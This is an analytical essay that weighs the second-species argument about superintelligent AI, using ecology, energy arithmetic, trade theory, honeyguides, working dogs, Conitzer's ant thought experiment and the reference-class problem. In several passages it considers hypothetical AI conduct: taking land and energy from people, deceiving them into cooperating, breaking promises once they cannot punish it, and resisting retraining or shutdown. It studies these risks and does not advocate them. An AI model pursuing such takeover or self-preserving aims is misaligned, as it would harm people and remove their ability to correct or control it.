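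Introduced predators are also far more likely than introduced competitors to wipe out native species, according to *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*. Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, note that ecologists still dispute whether introduced species can displace natives by competition at all. They think it could happen when people keep bringing in large numbers of a species and free it from its natural enemies.

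Humans rarely eat what gorillas eat, so they do not fit the textbook case of two species competing for the same food. Instead, they clear the forest and grow something else. This removes most of the ways weaker competitors survive in nature, because farmers irrigate through droughts, fence off the corners of fields and return every year. The competitive exclusion principle therefore predicts the effects of farming better than it predicts what happens to plankton.

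### Why people cannot do without nature

People need wild or half-wild nature more for some things than for others. Alexandra-Maria Klein and colleagues found in 2007 that 87 of the world's 115 leading food crops depend at least partly on animals for pollination. But wheat, rice and maize do not, and most of the other crops would still produce something, so later estimates put the loss of total harvest without pollinators at under 10%. Soil is harder to replace, and FAO estimates that 1.7 billion people live where damage to the land has lowered crop yields. Forests, soils and oceans also absorb about half of the carbon dioxide people emit, which slows climate change.

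Oxygen is the least urgent of these needs. The air holds enough for people to breathe for hundreds of thousands of years, so if all plants died, people would starve long before they suffocated.

These needs limit how much damage people can do without harming themselves, but they protect few specific animals. California's almond growers need bees, but they rent about two million hives of honeybees every spring, so they can manage without the wild bees that once lived there. Farmers also need healthy soil, but it does not depend on gorillas, and most threatened species could disappear without causing any harvest to fail.

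### How much land an AI would need

An AI does not eat, so it does not need land to grow food, and it could run on solar panels in a desert. How much land that leaves for people depends on how much electricity it uses. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, for AI and all their other work. That is about 1.7% of world consumption, which was 28,600 terawatt-hours according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

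The world's data centres use 485 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 55 gigawatts. A large solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so 5,500 square kilometres of panels could supply them all. Farmland covers about 8,700 times that area. FAO counts 41.5 million square kilometres of desert, ice, bare ground and built-up land. Solar panels on a tenth of that land would produce about 750 times the electricity data centres use now.

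At today's scale, AI has almost no reason to compete with people for land. But data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, the panels needed to supply it would cover a tenth of those deserts and other barren places after about 42 years, and an area as large as all the world's farmland after about 58. If it doubled every year, they would do so after about 10 and 13 years. More efficient computers might not prevent this. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet total use has kept rising because people find more for AI to do.

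Farmland could also supply far more energy to an AI than it does to people. The world's 48 million square kilometres of farms feed about eight billion people, whose bodies run on roughly 100 watts each, or 0.8 terawatts in total. Solar panels on the same land would produce about 480 terawatts, 600 times as much. An AI that had covered the deserts with solar panels and still wanted more power would have the same kind of reason to take a wheat field that farmers had for draining marshes.

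The Lotka–Volterra equation describes breeding populations and does not strictly apply to machines, but what it shows about niche overlap still applies. Humans and AI could have very different niches and still come into conflict if one grew thousands of times larger than the other.

### The argument that AI cannot follow the paths of past extinctions

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 article by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, argues from ecology that more intelligent species do not naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. The researchers know of no case in which a nonhuman species wiped out a less intelligent one. (The rats that ate island snails come close, though people brought them.) They also note that less intelligent organisms have destroyed more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of land plants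 changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species.

They argue that one species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, hunting it, or changing its climate or surroundings, and that current AI does none of these things. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, materials and chips. It could not hunt people unless somebody gave it control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments can refuse to do. Its carbon emissions are small compared with those of transport and construction, and people decide how many data centres to build.

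Richards and colleagues add that AI systems cannot maintain themselves. They argue that a superintelligence would see that it needed people as much as people need the plants that make oxygen, and would try to preserve humanity. They therefore consider cooperation far more likely than conflict, and argue that every large step towards an economy without human workers would give people a chance to intervene.

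The comparison with plants is less comforting than Richards and colleagues intend. People need plants but have still cleared a large part of the world's forests, because they need only enough plants of the useful kinds. An AI that needed technicians would have a reason to look after technicians, but not necessarily other people. The Devonian example also supports the people they argue against. As those plants grew, they caused changes that killed species that had nothing to do with them, without hunting anything or trying to win a contest.

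Richards and colleagues qualify their claim with "for now." They accept that if mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data-centre construction were all fully automated, a superintelligent AI might decide that people were superfluous or a drain on resources. Soares would agree, but he and Richards's group disagree about how soon this could happen and whether people would stop it in time.

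### Soares's answer on energy

According to Soares, an indifferent AI that no longer needed people would want energy for its own projects and could get it from both sunlight and living things. It would burn a forest if the wood yielded more energy than collecting it used. Soares guessed from memory that burning the living things on a square metre of land releases about ten times the energy that the land receives from sunlight in a day.

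The guess is close. Plants hold roughly 450 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of them would release about as much energy as the land receives from the sun in a week. An AI that could wait a week would have little reason to destroy nature for that energy. But the same amount would meet humanity's present energy use for more than 25 years, so it might tempt an AI that was short of power and in a hurry.

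Heat is a more serious danger, because almost all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that as computing grows, it must release more heat into the Earth's delicately balanced climate. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap about 2,000 terawatts of extra heat and eventually warm the planet by around 3°C. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy of all kinds. A computing industry that used a hundred times as much, supplied by nuclear fission or fusion, would directly release as much heat as that doubling would trap. Solar panels on the ground would add much less, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway.

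A machine that needed no food could keep expanding until its equipment overheated, at temperatures that would kill every person. Humans could not expand that far without ruining their own harvests. Needing no living nature could therefore make an AI more dangerous to people than people have been to animals. The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, describes another outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares consider possible, in which an AI surrounds the sun with energy collectors and leaves the Earth dark.

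An AI in space would have less reason to use the Earth, which receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. Yudkowsky (2024) replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that sparing it would still mean giving up something. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but won't hand over unless he wants to. The reply is right for a wholly indifferent AI, which would have a reason not to spare the Earth and no reason to spare it. But as Christiano argued, an AI that cared even slightly could choose to spare it.

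The reply also assumes that the AI would want all the sunlight it could get. Yudkowsky defends this by imagining that OpenAI built an AI that went off to the woods with one solar panel and troubled nobody. He argues that the company would call it a failure and build a different one. This is a good reason to expect companies to keep making AIs that work hard at difficult tasks, but it is weaker evidence that such an AI would have goals with no end point, because an AI can work very hard at a task and then stop.

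### What AI still needs from people

In 2026, Richards and colleagues are still right that AI depends on people. Construction crews lay the cables and pour the concrete for data centres, and the work is falling behind demand. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, memory chips and chip packaging among the causes of the delay. The IEA expects the shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Armed forces have attacked data centres in war zones, which shows that people can still destroy AI's hardware.

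But the dependence hasn't made people cautious. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by another 75% in 2026. In November it projected that data centres would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), about twice the 2025 figure. Richards and colleagues discuss whether a superintelligence might trick people into building its power plants, and recommend teaching the public to recognise manipulation, but companies are already building the plants because they expect to make money. Some communities have fought data centres near their homes, though mostly over electricity prices and the local environment.

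Data centres' other physical demands are small so far. A 2025 IEA report estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used to generate their electricity. Farms withdraw about 5,000 times as much. Meta's site in Louisiana began with about nine square kilometres, which is large for a building project but no bigger than a few American farms.

Richards and colleagues expected robots to improve much more slowly than software. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and most of them did one repeated job in a fixed place. The Japanese company FANUC has long run a factory where robots build other robots, unattended for up to a month. People still design the factory, bring in the parts and fix what breaks. Chip plants are among the most automated factories, yet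 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC delayed its first Arizona plant in 2023 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the machines.

This gap may close faster than it has so far. Investors are betting that it will, and the IEA reports that venture capital for using AI in industrial innovation nearly doubled in 2025. Better AI also helps robots handle unfamiliar objects and surroundings, the ability they lack most. But AI cannot make steel cool faster or ships cross an ocean overnight, so even a superintelligence would need time to replace human physical labor.

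### What would end the dependence

AI would stop needing people once machines could keep themselves running and make their own replacements. They would have to mine and refine metals, make chips, generate power, repair the grid and build more robots, with no step that only a person could do. One test is whether the data centres would still be working and growing ten years after every human stopped going to work. At present most would lose power within days or weeks.

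An AI could pass this test without automating the whole economy, because it would not need the parts that feed, clothe and entertain people. Chips last for years, so an AI with a large stock of them would first need power, repairs and robots, and could learn to run a chip factory while the old chips wore out. Human workers could fill the remaining gaps for pay or under threat. A few million workers might be enough, in which case the AI's dependence on human labor would give it no reason to protect the other eight billion people.

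Richards and colleagues are right that people could intervene along the way, since mines and power stations are hard to automate in secret. But companies would automate each one to save money, and customers would welcome the lower prices. To keep AI dependent on people, governments would have to reserve some step for them, such as running chip factories, and get rival countries to accept the extra cost too.

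## Language, trade and the power to design the stronger party

Humans can speak, make promises and refuse to work, so some people hope that a superintelligent AI would trade with them instead of harming them. As long as AI depends on technicians and construction crews, those workers can ask for something in return, which gorillas have never been able to do. Humans also build the AI and can try to choose its goals, whereas gorillas had no influence over how humans evolved.

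### "We don't trade with ants"

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often say, "We don't trade with ants." The saying implies that ants are too weak and stupid to have anything to offer. Katja Grace (2023), who co-wrote AI Impacts' version of the second-species argument, thinks this is mostly wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, look for leaks inside walls and carry glue to cracks. People can kill ants and take their crumbs, but they can't force them to do this work.

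Ants would also be cheap. Grace estimates that a million of them eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost $3 in sugar, and she allows $5 in case they wanted more. A colony of meat ants takes about three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, or about 70 grams a day. That is more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria, and a human cleaner in the United States costs around $35 an hour. The figures are inconsistent, since a colony that eats 2 kilograms a day must carry home far more than 70 grams. She has overestimated how much the ants eat or underestimated how much they collect, and correcting either would strengthen her case.

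Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or offer them something in return. Ants may also be unable to remember an agreement made five minutes earlier. If ants could understand that leaving a house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. AI systems can already talk to people, so the language barrier would not apply to them. A superintelligence might have ideas that no human could grasp, but Grace argues that trade needs very few shared ideas, giving as one example "go over there and we won't kill you".

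That example is closer to a threat than a trade, and it would help people only if they had somewhere to go. Grace also concedes that ants can do many things people can't, while an AI might eventually do everything better than people. But she argues that an AI could become very powerful before then, so people might stay useful for some jobs for a while.

### Would a superintelligence pay for human work?

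People could in theory find work even if AI were better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. In David Ricardo's example from 1817, England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. Portugal is better at both. But if England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they swap a unit of cloth for a unit of wine, England gets one unit of each for 200 hours of work instead of 220, and Portugal for 160 instead of 170. *On comparative advantage and AGI* describes a tool that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind built to show how the same reasoning applies to humans and AI.

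Ricardo compared trading with not trading, but a much stronger party can also take what the weaker one has. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who can make 100 cat videos a day and an AI that could make 500 with the energy the person uses on one. If the AI seized the person's energy, it could make 50,000 videos a day. If a failed attempt cost it only one video, trying would be worthwhile even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage did not save horses once cars arrived.

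*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that the theory never applied to horses, because they could not refuse to work. Trade benefits both sides only if each can walk away and nobody can take what it owns. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he might still have the Portuguese make wine and the English make cloth, since that is efficient, but he would decide whether the Portuguese gained from it. One argument in *Comparative advantage and AI* is that a party with no leverage might get an offer no better than a painless death in return for not fighting back.

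Language and trade have not reliably protected people from stronger people, either. Native Americans traded furs to Europeans for metal tools for more than two centuries, and the two sides signed treaties. In 1868 the US government promised the Sioux the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota. Prospectors found gold there, and in 1877 Congress took the land.

An AI might also distrust human workers. If one in a hundred sabotaged power stations, it could prefer slower machines that never did. The main objections to relying on trade are that an AI could replace people with something better and that nobody could make it keep its side of the bargain. Both objections apply to the few animals that have something like an exchange with people.

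### The honeyguide's bargain

The greater honeyguide is an African bird that eats beeswax but can rarely get at it without help. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues, 2022) describes how the bird chatters to a person and then flies towards a bees' nest. The person subdues the bees with smoke, opens the nest and takes the honey, and the bird eats the wax left behind.

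Honey hunters in northern Mozambique start this exchange with a single call to the bird, a trill followed by a grunt. *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* reports an experiment in which this call doubled the chance that a bird would guide them, from about 33% to 66%, compared with other sounds of similar loudness. It also raised the chance of finding a nest this way from 17% to 54%. This supports Grace's view that trade needs very little shared language.

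People decide how much wax the honeyguide gets, however. With the bird's help, the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, find bees' nests at more than six times their usual rate, according to *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza-honeyguide interactions* (Wood, Pontzer and colleagues, 2014). Yet they hide, bury or burn the leftover comb, because a hungry bird is more likely to guide them again. Yao hunters in Mozambique do leave wax. In *To Bees or Not to Bees* (Lloyd‐Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode, 2025), all 21 hunters who discussed the practice said they left wax partly to keep the bird guiding them.

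Some African peoples believe that a cheated honeyguide takes revenge by leading people to a lion or a snake. Lloyd-Jones and colleagues found that four of 108 hunts in 2018 ended at a snake or a dead animal instead of a nest. This was no more common where hunters had recently left nests unopened, and so given the birds no wax, though the sample was too small to be conclusive. The researchers think the birds probably misremember where the nests are. Honeyguides keep guiding people who withhold wax, so they seem to have no way to make people share it fairly. An AI that understood human motives better than the Hadza understand the bird's could likewise work out the least it had to give people.

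Partnerships like this often end when people find a substitute. Van der Wal and colleagues report that beekeeping and other sources of sugar are replacing the honeyguide in parts of Africa. Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues found in *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (2025) that hunting with the birds is still common in Eswatini, but mainly as a pastime for boys herding cattle. The bird can survive without the partnership because it also eats insects and people have left it plenty of places to live. People would be much worse off if an AI stopped trading with them and also wanted their land.

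### Working dogs

Dogs understand human signals far better than honeyguides do, and they work for food and praise, but they cannot quit. The US military had trained about 10,000 dogs by the end of the Second World War, many of them donated by families. According to *Military Working Dogs* (Cruse, 2015), it then spent considerable money preparing them for civilian life and returning them to their owners where it could. Later it treated its dogs much worse, above all in the Vietnam War. It still classed them as equipment in 2015, but handlers could adopt them by then.

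Adoption became possible after U.S. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett read in 2000 about an ailing Marine Corps dog named Robby and feared that the Marines would put him down. The bill he introduced would have ended the routine killing of dogs that could no longer work, and provided that the defense secretary "shall" offer them for adoption. In the final law, *Public Law 106-446* (2000), the secretary "may" do so. Bartlett said in the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian Life for the Dogs of War* that the dogs deserved a dignified retirement "in return for" their service. But the dogs had agreed to nothing and could not object when Congress weakened the terms, so they depended on people who cared about them.

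Unlike the dogs, humans could ask for terms before doing the work. This would probably improve how an AI treated people for as long as it needed them. It would not by itself keep them in control, unless they bargained early for something the AI could not easily take back, such as a permanent hold on the supply of chips. Grace's argument also omits a drawback of language, which is that an AI that can talk to people can deceive them and might persuade them to cooperate for nothing.

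### If ants had designed humans

The power to shape the AI could matter more than the power to bargain with it, because shaping it could change what it wants. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had this power over humans. He assumes the shaping worked, so the humans do what the ants ask, and he tells the story in seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants.

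In the simplest memoir, humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters. They are content with this and never develop science, so when a disease kills the ants, they do not know what to do. In another, the humans have more freedom but get their greatest satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They therefore breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, release them beside the ants and spear them, sometimes after the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance because they have no concept of a farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

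Stricter rules prevent such schemes but also stop the humans from helping. If the humans are allowed only to give advice, they can tell ants where food is but cannot explain a fungal infection. If they are allowed only to act in ways that ants would recognise, they can steer an infected ant away from its colony but cannot use a fungicide, and many colonies die.

Under looser rules, humans make the decisions for the ants. One group of humans treats the anthill as sacred and expands across the galaxy to protect it, while the ants stay on Earth without knowing what a planet is. Another sets up a council to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. The council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that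 understood the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

The thought experiment makes a good case that perfect obedience would not be enough, since the weaker party can only forbid what it can imagine. It is weaker evidence that people would come to harm. When the humans merely fail to stop the fungus, the ants are no worse off than if humans had never existed. But Conitzer thinks that if the ants understood the anteater farms, they would rather have no humans around.

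### What an AI can learn from human writing

Conitzer's ants could specify only a few things. Developers of modern AI start with a large advantage, because the writing their models learn from includes the story of King Midas and many explanations of why he did not want his food turned to gold. A model trained on this writing can work out that someone who offers a reward for dead anteaters wants the ants to live, and would not want people to farm anteaters to collect it. Developers can also describe a new situation to the model in ordinary language and correct its answer. And people can learn new concepts from an AI, whereas ants could never learn them from humans.

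Conitzer considers a similar reply, that language, culture and help from AI might let people understand more and more of what a superintelligence was doing. He finds this fairly plausible but suspects that something important would still be beyond them. He notes that after a century, people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics.

Human concepts may also fail to settle new questions. If people care what happens to ghosts, an AI that knows ghosts don't exist has no obvious way to respect their wishes. People also disagree about whether a copy of someone's brain in a computer would be the same person, so an AI could not find the answer by studying what they have written. Learning from text makes an AI less likely to harm people through misunderstanding, but it offers much less protection from an AI that, like a con artist, understands people but doesn't care about them.

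Still, unlike the ancestors of gorillas, people can design the stronger party, and their choices could change both who is in control and how people are treated. Developers might build an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, which would keep people in control. Or they might build one that cares about people, which would improve how people are treated even if they lost control. Developers could also decide not to build a superintelligence at all.

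### Acting before the gap is large

Both advantages shrink as AI becomes more capable. People could strike the best bargains while an AI still depended on their labour, and they would need a way to enforce those bargains before that dependence ended. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an AI would trade with people who already had guarantees to protect them, but the prospect of trade would not itself provide that protection.

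Design depends even more on timing. If a weak model has the wrong aims, developers can retrain or delete it, but a superintelligence might be able to stop them. Yet Conitzer expects the methods researchers can usefully test today to be among the least likely to work on a superintelligence, because a model that people can follow will not show them options they could never have thought of. He suggests that people might get help from advanced AI that is not yet superhuman, or take a long time to think the problem through, if they can avoid a race to build superintelligence first.

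Designing the AI well could also make bargaining with it more useful. If developers built an AI that kept its promises even when it gained nothing by doing so, people could still rely on an early agreement after the AI had stopped needing them. Developers can already test whether their models keep promises, but an AI that keeps them while people can punish it might break them once people lose that power.

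## Choosing which cases to compare with

Different animals suggest different futures for people under a superintelligent AI. The great auk is extinct, broiler chickens number in the billions, and retired research chimpanzees live in a sanctuary. The honeyguide, a bird that leads people to wild bees' nests, gets wax from those nests as long as people have no easier source of sugar. The choice of which cases to count can determine the forecast.

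### The reference-class problem

A 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons wants to know her chance of dying within a year. Suppose 1% of 60-year-old women die within a year, as do 2% of those who smoke and 0.4% of those who run marathons. All three figures are correct, and she belongs to all three groups.

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed this problem in the 1940s and advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That doesn't help the woman, because the smokers and the runners only partly overlap, and no insurer has records of many 60-year-olds who do both. Narrowing the class further would eventually leave only her in it.

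In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects everyone who uses probabilities, including those who treat them as degrees of belief instead of frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also argues that the hard part is deciding which facts should guide one's confidence. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) finds that statistics can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions, but cannot remove it for a single case. A weather forecaster can check thousands of forecasts against what happened, but nobody can do this for the arrival of superintelligence, which would happen once.

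The arrival of a superintelligent AI belongs to several classes of events with very different records. It would be a meeting between a stronger and a weaker party, which has often gone badly for the weaker one. It would also introduce a new technology, and no technology has wiped out humanity. Some people also predict it will be an apocalypse, and no predicted apocalypse has happened, though if one had, nobody would be left to record it.

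### Tests of a good analogy

One way to choose is to look for cases that resemble the new one in the features that matter. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains why counting similarities does not work. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might suggest that Mars could have simple life too. Mars is freezing today, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold hinders life, so this extra similarity makes life on Mars less likely.

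The same can happen with AI. An AI that learned from human writing resembles people more than one that did not, which seems to strengthen the comparison with how people treat animals. But if it learned sympathy from that writing, the resemblance would make it less dangerous.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that a good analogy in science needs observable similarities between the two cases, a causal link between those similarities and the outcome, and no known difference in an essential feature. Physicists once based their theory of heat on a comparison with a flowing fluid. On Hesse's account, the comparison became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

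The causal requirement is slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning as it attracted electricity. He was right, although he knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to this attraction.

Paul Bartha's version, published in 2010, avoids this difficulty. It requires a clear connection, causal or not, between the shared features and the outcome in the known case, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case. For the frogs in the drained marsh, the connection consists of the farmer's need for the land, the frogs' weakness and the farmer's indifference. A critic of the analogy has to show that one of these would be missing with an AI.

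### Three ways of counting

Even people who agree to use all animals can reach opposite conclusions, because they can count species, individuals or body mass.

Counting species gives the most reassuring result. *Circling the drain* reports that biologists have recorded just under 700 vertebrate species as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over about 520 years. Biologists know of more than 70,000 vertebrate species, so about 99% of the known species survive. Many other losses have gone unrecorded.

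The species count also changes when biologists redraw the boundaries between species. *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* (Fräßdorf, 2026) describes four mulgaras, small Australian marsupials, that joined the extinct list in July. Biologists first described three of them as species in 2023, and none had been found alive for at least 60 years.

A surviving species may also have lost nearly all of its range. The numbat, another Australian marsupial, has recovered from about 300 animals to between 2,000 and 3,000, and the IUCN no longer classes it as threatened, but it lives on only about 0.04% of its original range.

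Counting individuals shows how many animals a surviving species has lost. More than half of the world's bird species are declining, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025). Down To Earth puts the share at 61%, up from 44% in 2016.

*Circling the drain* estimates that in 2015 domestic animals made up 76% of the body mass of vertebrates, people 23% and wild animals 1%. These figures leave out birds, amphibians, seals and evidently fish.

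| What one counts | Result | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Species | About 99% of known vertebrate species have not been recorded as extinct | Most survive |
| Individuals | Numbers are falling in more than half of bird species | Most wild ones declined |
| Body mass | Domestic animals outweigh wild land animals by about 76 to 1 | Most are farmed |

All the conclusions are true, because each describes something different. They also depend on which animals one counts. If one includes fish, most vertebrate mass is wild, because fish contain about seven times as much carbon as livestock. Wild birds alive at any moment probably outnumber chickens by about two to one.

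Estimates of the total weight of wild mammals today vary widely, and the total before people spread is even harder to establish. By one widely cited estimate, people, their livestock and wild land mammals together now weigh about 4.5 times as much as large land mammals did before the Ice Age extinctions. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that readers have largely ignored how uncertain the pre-extinction figure is.

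For people, the right count depends on what they fear. Someone worried about extinction should count species, and by that measure an AI that kept 500 people alive would have spared humanity. If the worry is dying or living miserably, it makes more sense to count individuals and look at how they live. Body mass is a poor guide to either concern, though it shows how much of the available food and land goes to each group.

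### The great apes

Stuart Russell's gorilla problem suggests a narrower class, the nonhuman great apes. These seven species are the closest living animals to humans in ancestry and intelligence, and all are threatened. Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026) lists all three orangutans as critically endangered, the last category before extinction in the wild. The western gorilla is also critically endangered, and DW reported in 2016 that chimpanzees and bonobos were endangered, one category lower. Reports conflict on the eastern gorilla. Mongabay's *Ebola, twins and women-led conservation* (2026) lists it as endangered, while The Gorilla Organization's *Gorillas stay stable, but remain “Critically-Endangered”* still listed it as critically endangered after the October 2025 update.

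All nonhuman great ape species are threatened, compared with about 28% of all species on the Red List and 11.5% of birds. This doesn't mean that near-human intelligence puts a species at risk, because great apes are also large, breed slowly and live in tropical forests that people are clearing, all of which make a species vulnerable whatever its intelligence. Some losses also had little to do with human dominance, such as when an Ebola outbreak killed around 5,000 western lowland gorillas in the Republic of Congo in 2002 and 2003.

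The Tapanuli orangutan of Sumatra is the rarest great ape, with fewer than 800 left. Terra Daily's *Climate change-fuelled storm decimated world's rarest great ape* reports that landslides during a cyclone in November 2025 killed about 58 of them, or 7%. The people whose emissions made the storm worse had nothing against orangutans, and most had probably never heard of this species.

Comparing the two kinds of eastern gorilla is a better test of what causes apes to decline, because they belong to the same species and live in the same part of Africa. According to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), Grauer's gorillas have declined by about 60% in roughly 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. Mountain gorillas have increased from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000.

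Mountain gorillas and Grauer's gorillas have almost the same intelligence, so intelligence cannot explain the difference between them. Gorilla Journal's *Gorillas on the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species* attributes the difference to hunting. During the wars in eastern Congo, miners working illegally inside the parks killed thousands of Grauer's gorillas for food, while hunters do not target mountain gorillas for meat. Mountain gorillas have also had decades of guards, vets and cooperation between governments. In two community-run areas of Congo with sustained protection, Grauer's gorilla numbers have stayed fairly stable.

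Both kinds of gorilla are at people's mercy, which supports Russell's claim about control. How people treat them seems to depend partly on what those living nearby want from the animals and whether others pay to protect them. A forecaster who looked only at mountain gorillas would be far more hopeful about humanity than one who looked only at Grauer's gorillas.

### Neanderthals and other extinct humans

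Neanderthals were much closer to modern humans than any living ape is. They made complex tools, used fire and had brains about as large as ours. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, several thousand years after modern humans began settling in Europe. At least three other kinds of human, including the Denisovans of Asia, also died out within roughly the past 100,000 years. If we compare only with other humans who met our ancestors, none of those groups survives as a separate population.

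Researchers disagree about why Neanderthals went extinct. Modern humans may have outcompeted them for game, killed them or brought new diseases. Europe's climate was also unstable, and Neanderthals were few and scattered. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019) modelled small Neanderthal populations and found that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and random changes in population size could together have wiped them out within 10,000 years, even without modern humans. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017) found that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals through repeated migration from Africa, even without any advantage over them.

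Neanderthals also had children with modern humans. Most people with ancestry outside Africa have about 1% to 2% Neanderthal DNA, so Neanderthals may have disappeared partly because they were absorbed into a larger population. An AI could not absorb people this way, though the merger of humans and machines that Sam Altman hopes for would be roughly equivalent.

The Neanderthal case closely resembles the AI one on the surface but is weak on Hesse's causal test, because nobody knows whether modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals or whether intelligence decided the outcome. It does show that language, a large brain and close kinship with their rivals were not enough to save the Neanderthals.

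### Conquered peoples

Conquered human societies are a better match in one respect, because the weaker side could talk, trade and plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 that Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque each took control of a large region with a small force and fairly modest technical advantages. All three had help from local allies, and disease also helped Cortés and Pizarro. He concluded that an AI might be able to take over without being vastly more powerful than everyone else.

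Conquered peoples fared very differently. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British settled there in 1803. By 1847 only 47 remained in the settlement where the government had confined the survivors, though thousands of Tasmanians today descend from the island's first people. In India, about a thousand senior British officials governed some 300 million people, and the country became independent in 1947. British rule kept most Indians alive as workers and taxpayers, but it did not protect them from famines such as the one in Bengal in 1943, which killed two to three million people.

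The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that colonists who want land try to remove the people already living on it, while those who want labour need the people to stay. By this reasoning, an AI with capable robots and a growing need for energy would resemble the sheep farmers who settled Tasmania more than the officials in India. Critics can reply that a superintelligence might get land and energy in places where nobody lives, which the settlers could not do.

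This class is biased too. A tally of former colonies that gained independence leaves out peoples who never became countries, such as the Sioux, who never got the Black Hills back. The records are also most complete for societies that survived to write about their conquest.

### Species that help or ignore each other

Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, argues for comparing with a much wider class of cases, which includes all interactions between agents with conflicting goals. Most of them end in cooperation, avoidance or indifference. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among them, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues (2015) found that the wolves caught rodents in about two-thirds of their attempts while among the monkeys, compared with a quarter when hunting alone. People keep bees for pollination,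 swim away from jellyfish and ignore most plankton. Brennan-Marquez sees no reason why AI should be different, and thinks it unlikely to eradicate or subjugate people.

The argument corrects a tendency to remember only the disasters, but its reference class is too broad. It includes pairs of species that hardly affect each other, so adding more kinds of plankton would make the record look safer without telling us anything about people. It also mainly samples species that are still alive, which leaves out extinct ones such as the dodo.

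Brennan-Marquez adds that greater ability makes it easier to avoid people as well as to eliminate them, so it need not favor either option. That seems right when a strong agent is deciding how to deal with a rival. But he concedes that indifference can destroy bystanders, as it has in rainforests. Ability matters in those cases because it increases the scale of what the strong agent does, as the spread of farmland shows.

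### One powerful party, many times over

The classes of cases that involve animals under human power all have the same stronger party, humans. Using them to predict how a superintelligent AI would treat weaker species is like predicting a national election by interviewing 1,000 members of one political club, because even a large sample from one group may not represent others.

Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose the outcomes of n cases all vary by the same amount, with variance s², and any two of them have a correlation of r. The average then has a variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent cases would have a variance of s²/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent cases that the sample is worth:

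m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 cases and r = 0.5, m is 1,000/500.5, or about two. A million cases would still be worth about two, because m can never exceed 1/r. If r were 0.1, 1,000 cases would be worth about ten.

The value of 0.5 is only for illustration. Here r measures how much of the variation in the fate of weaker beings depends on who the stronger party is. Nobody can estimate r from the animal record, because that would require records from several kinds of stronger party.

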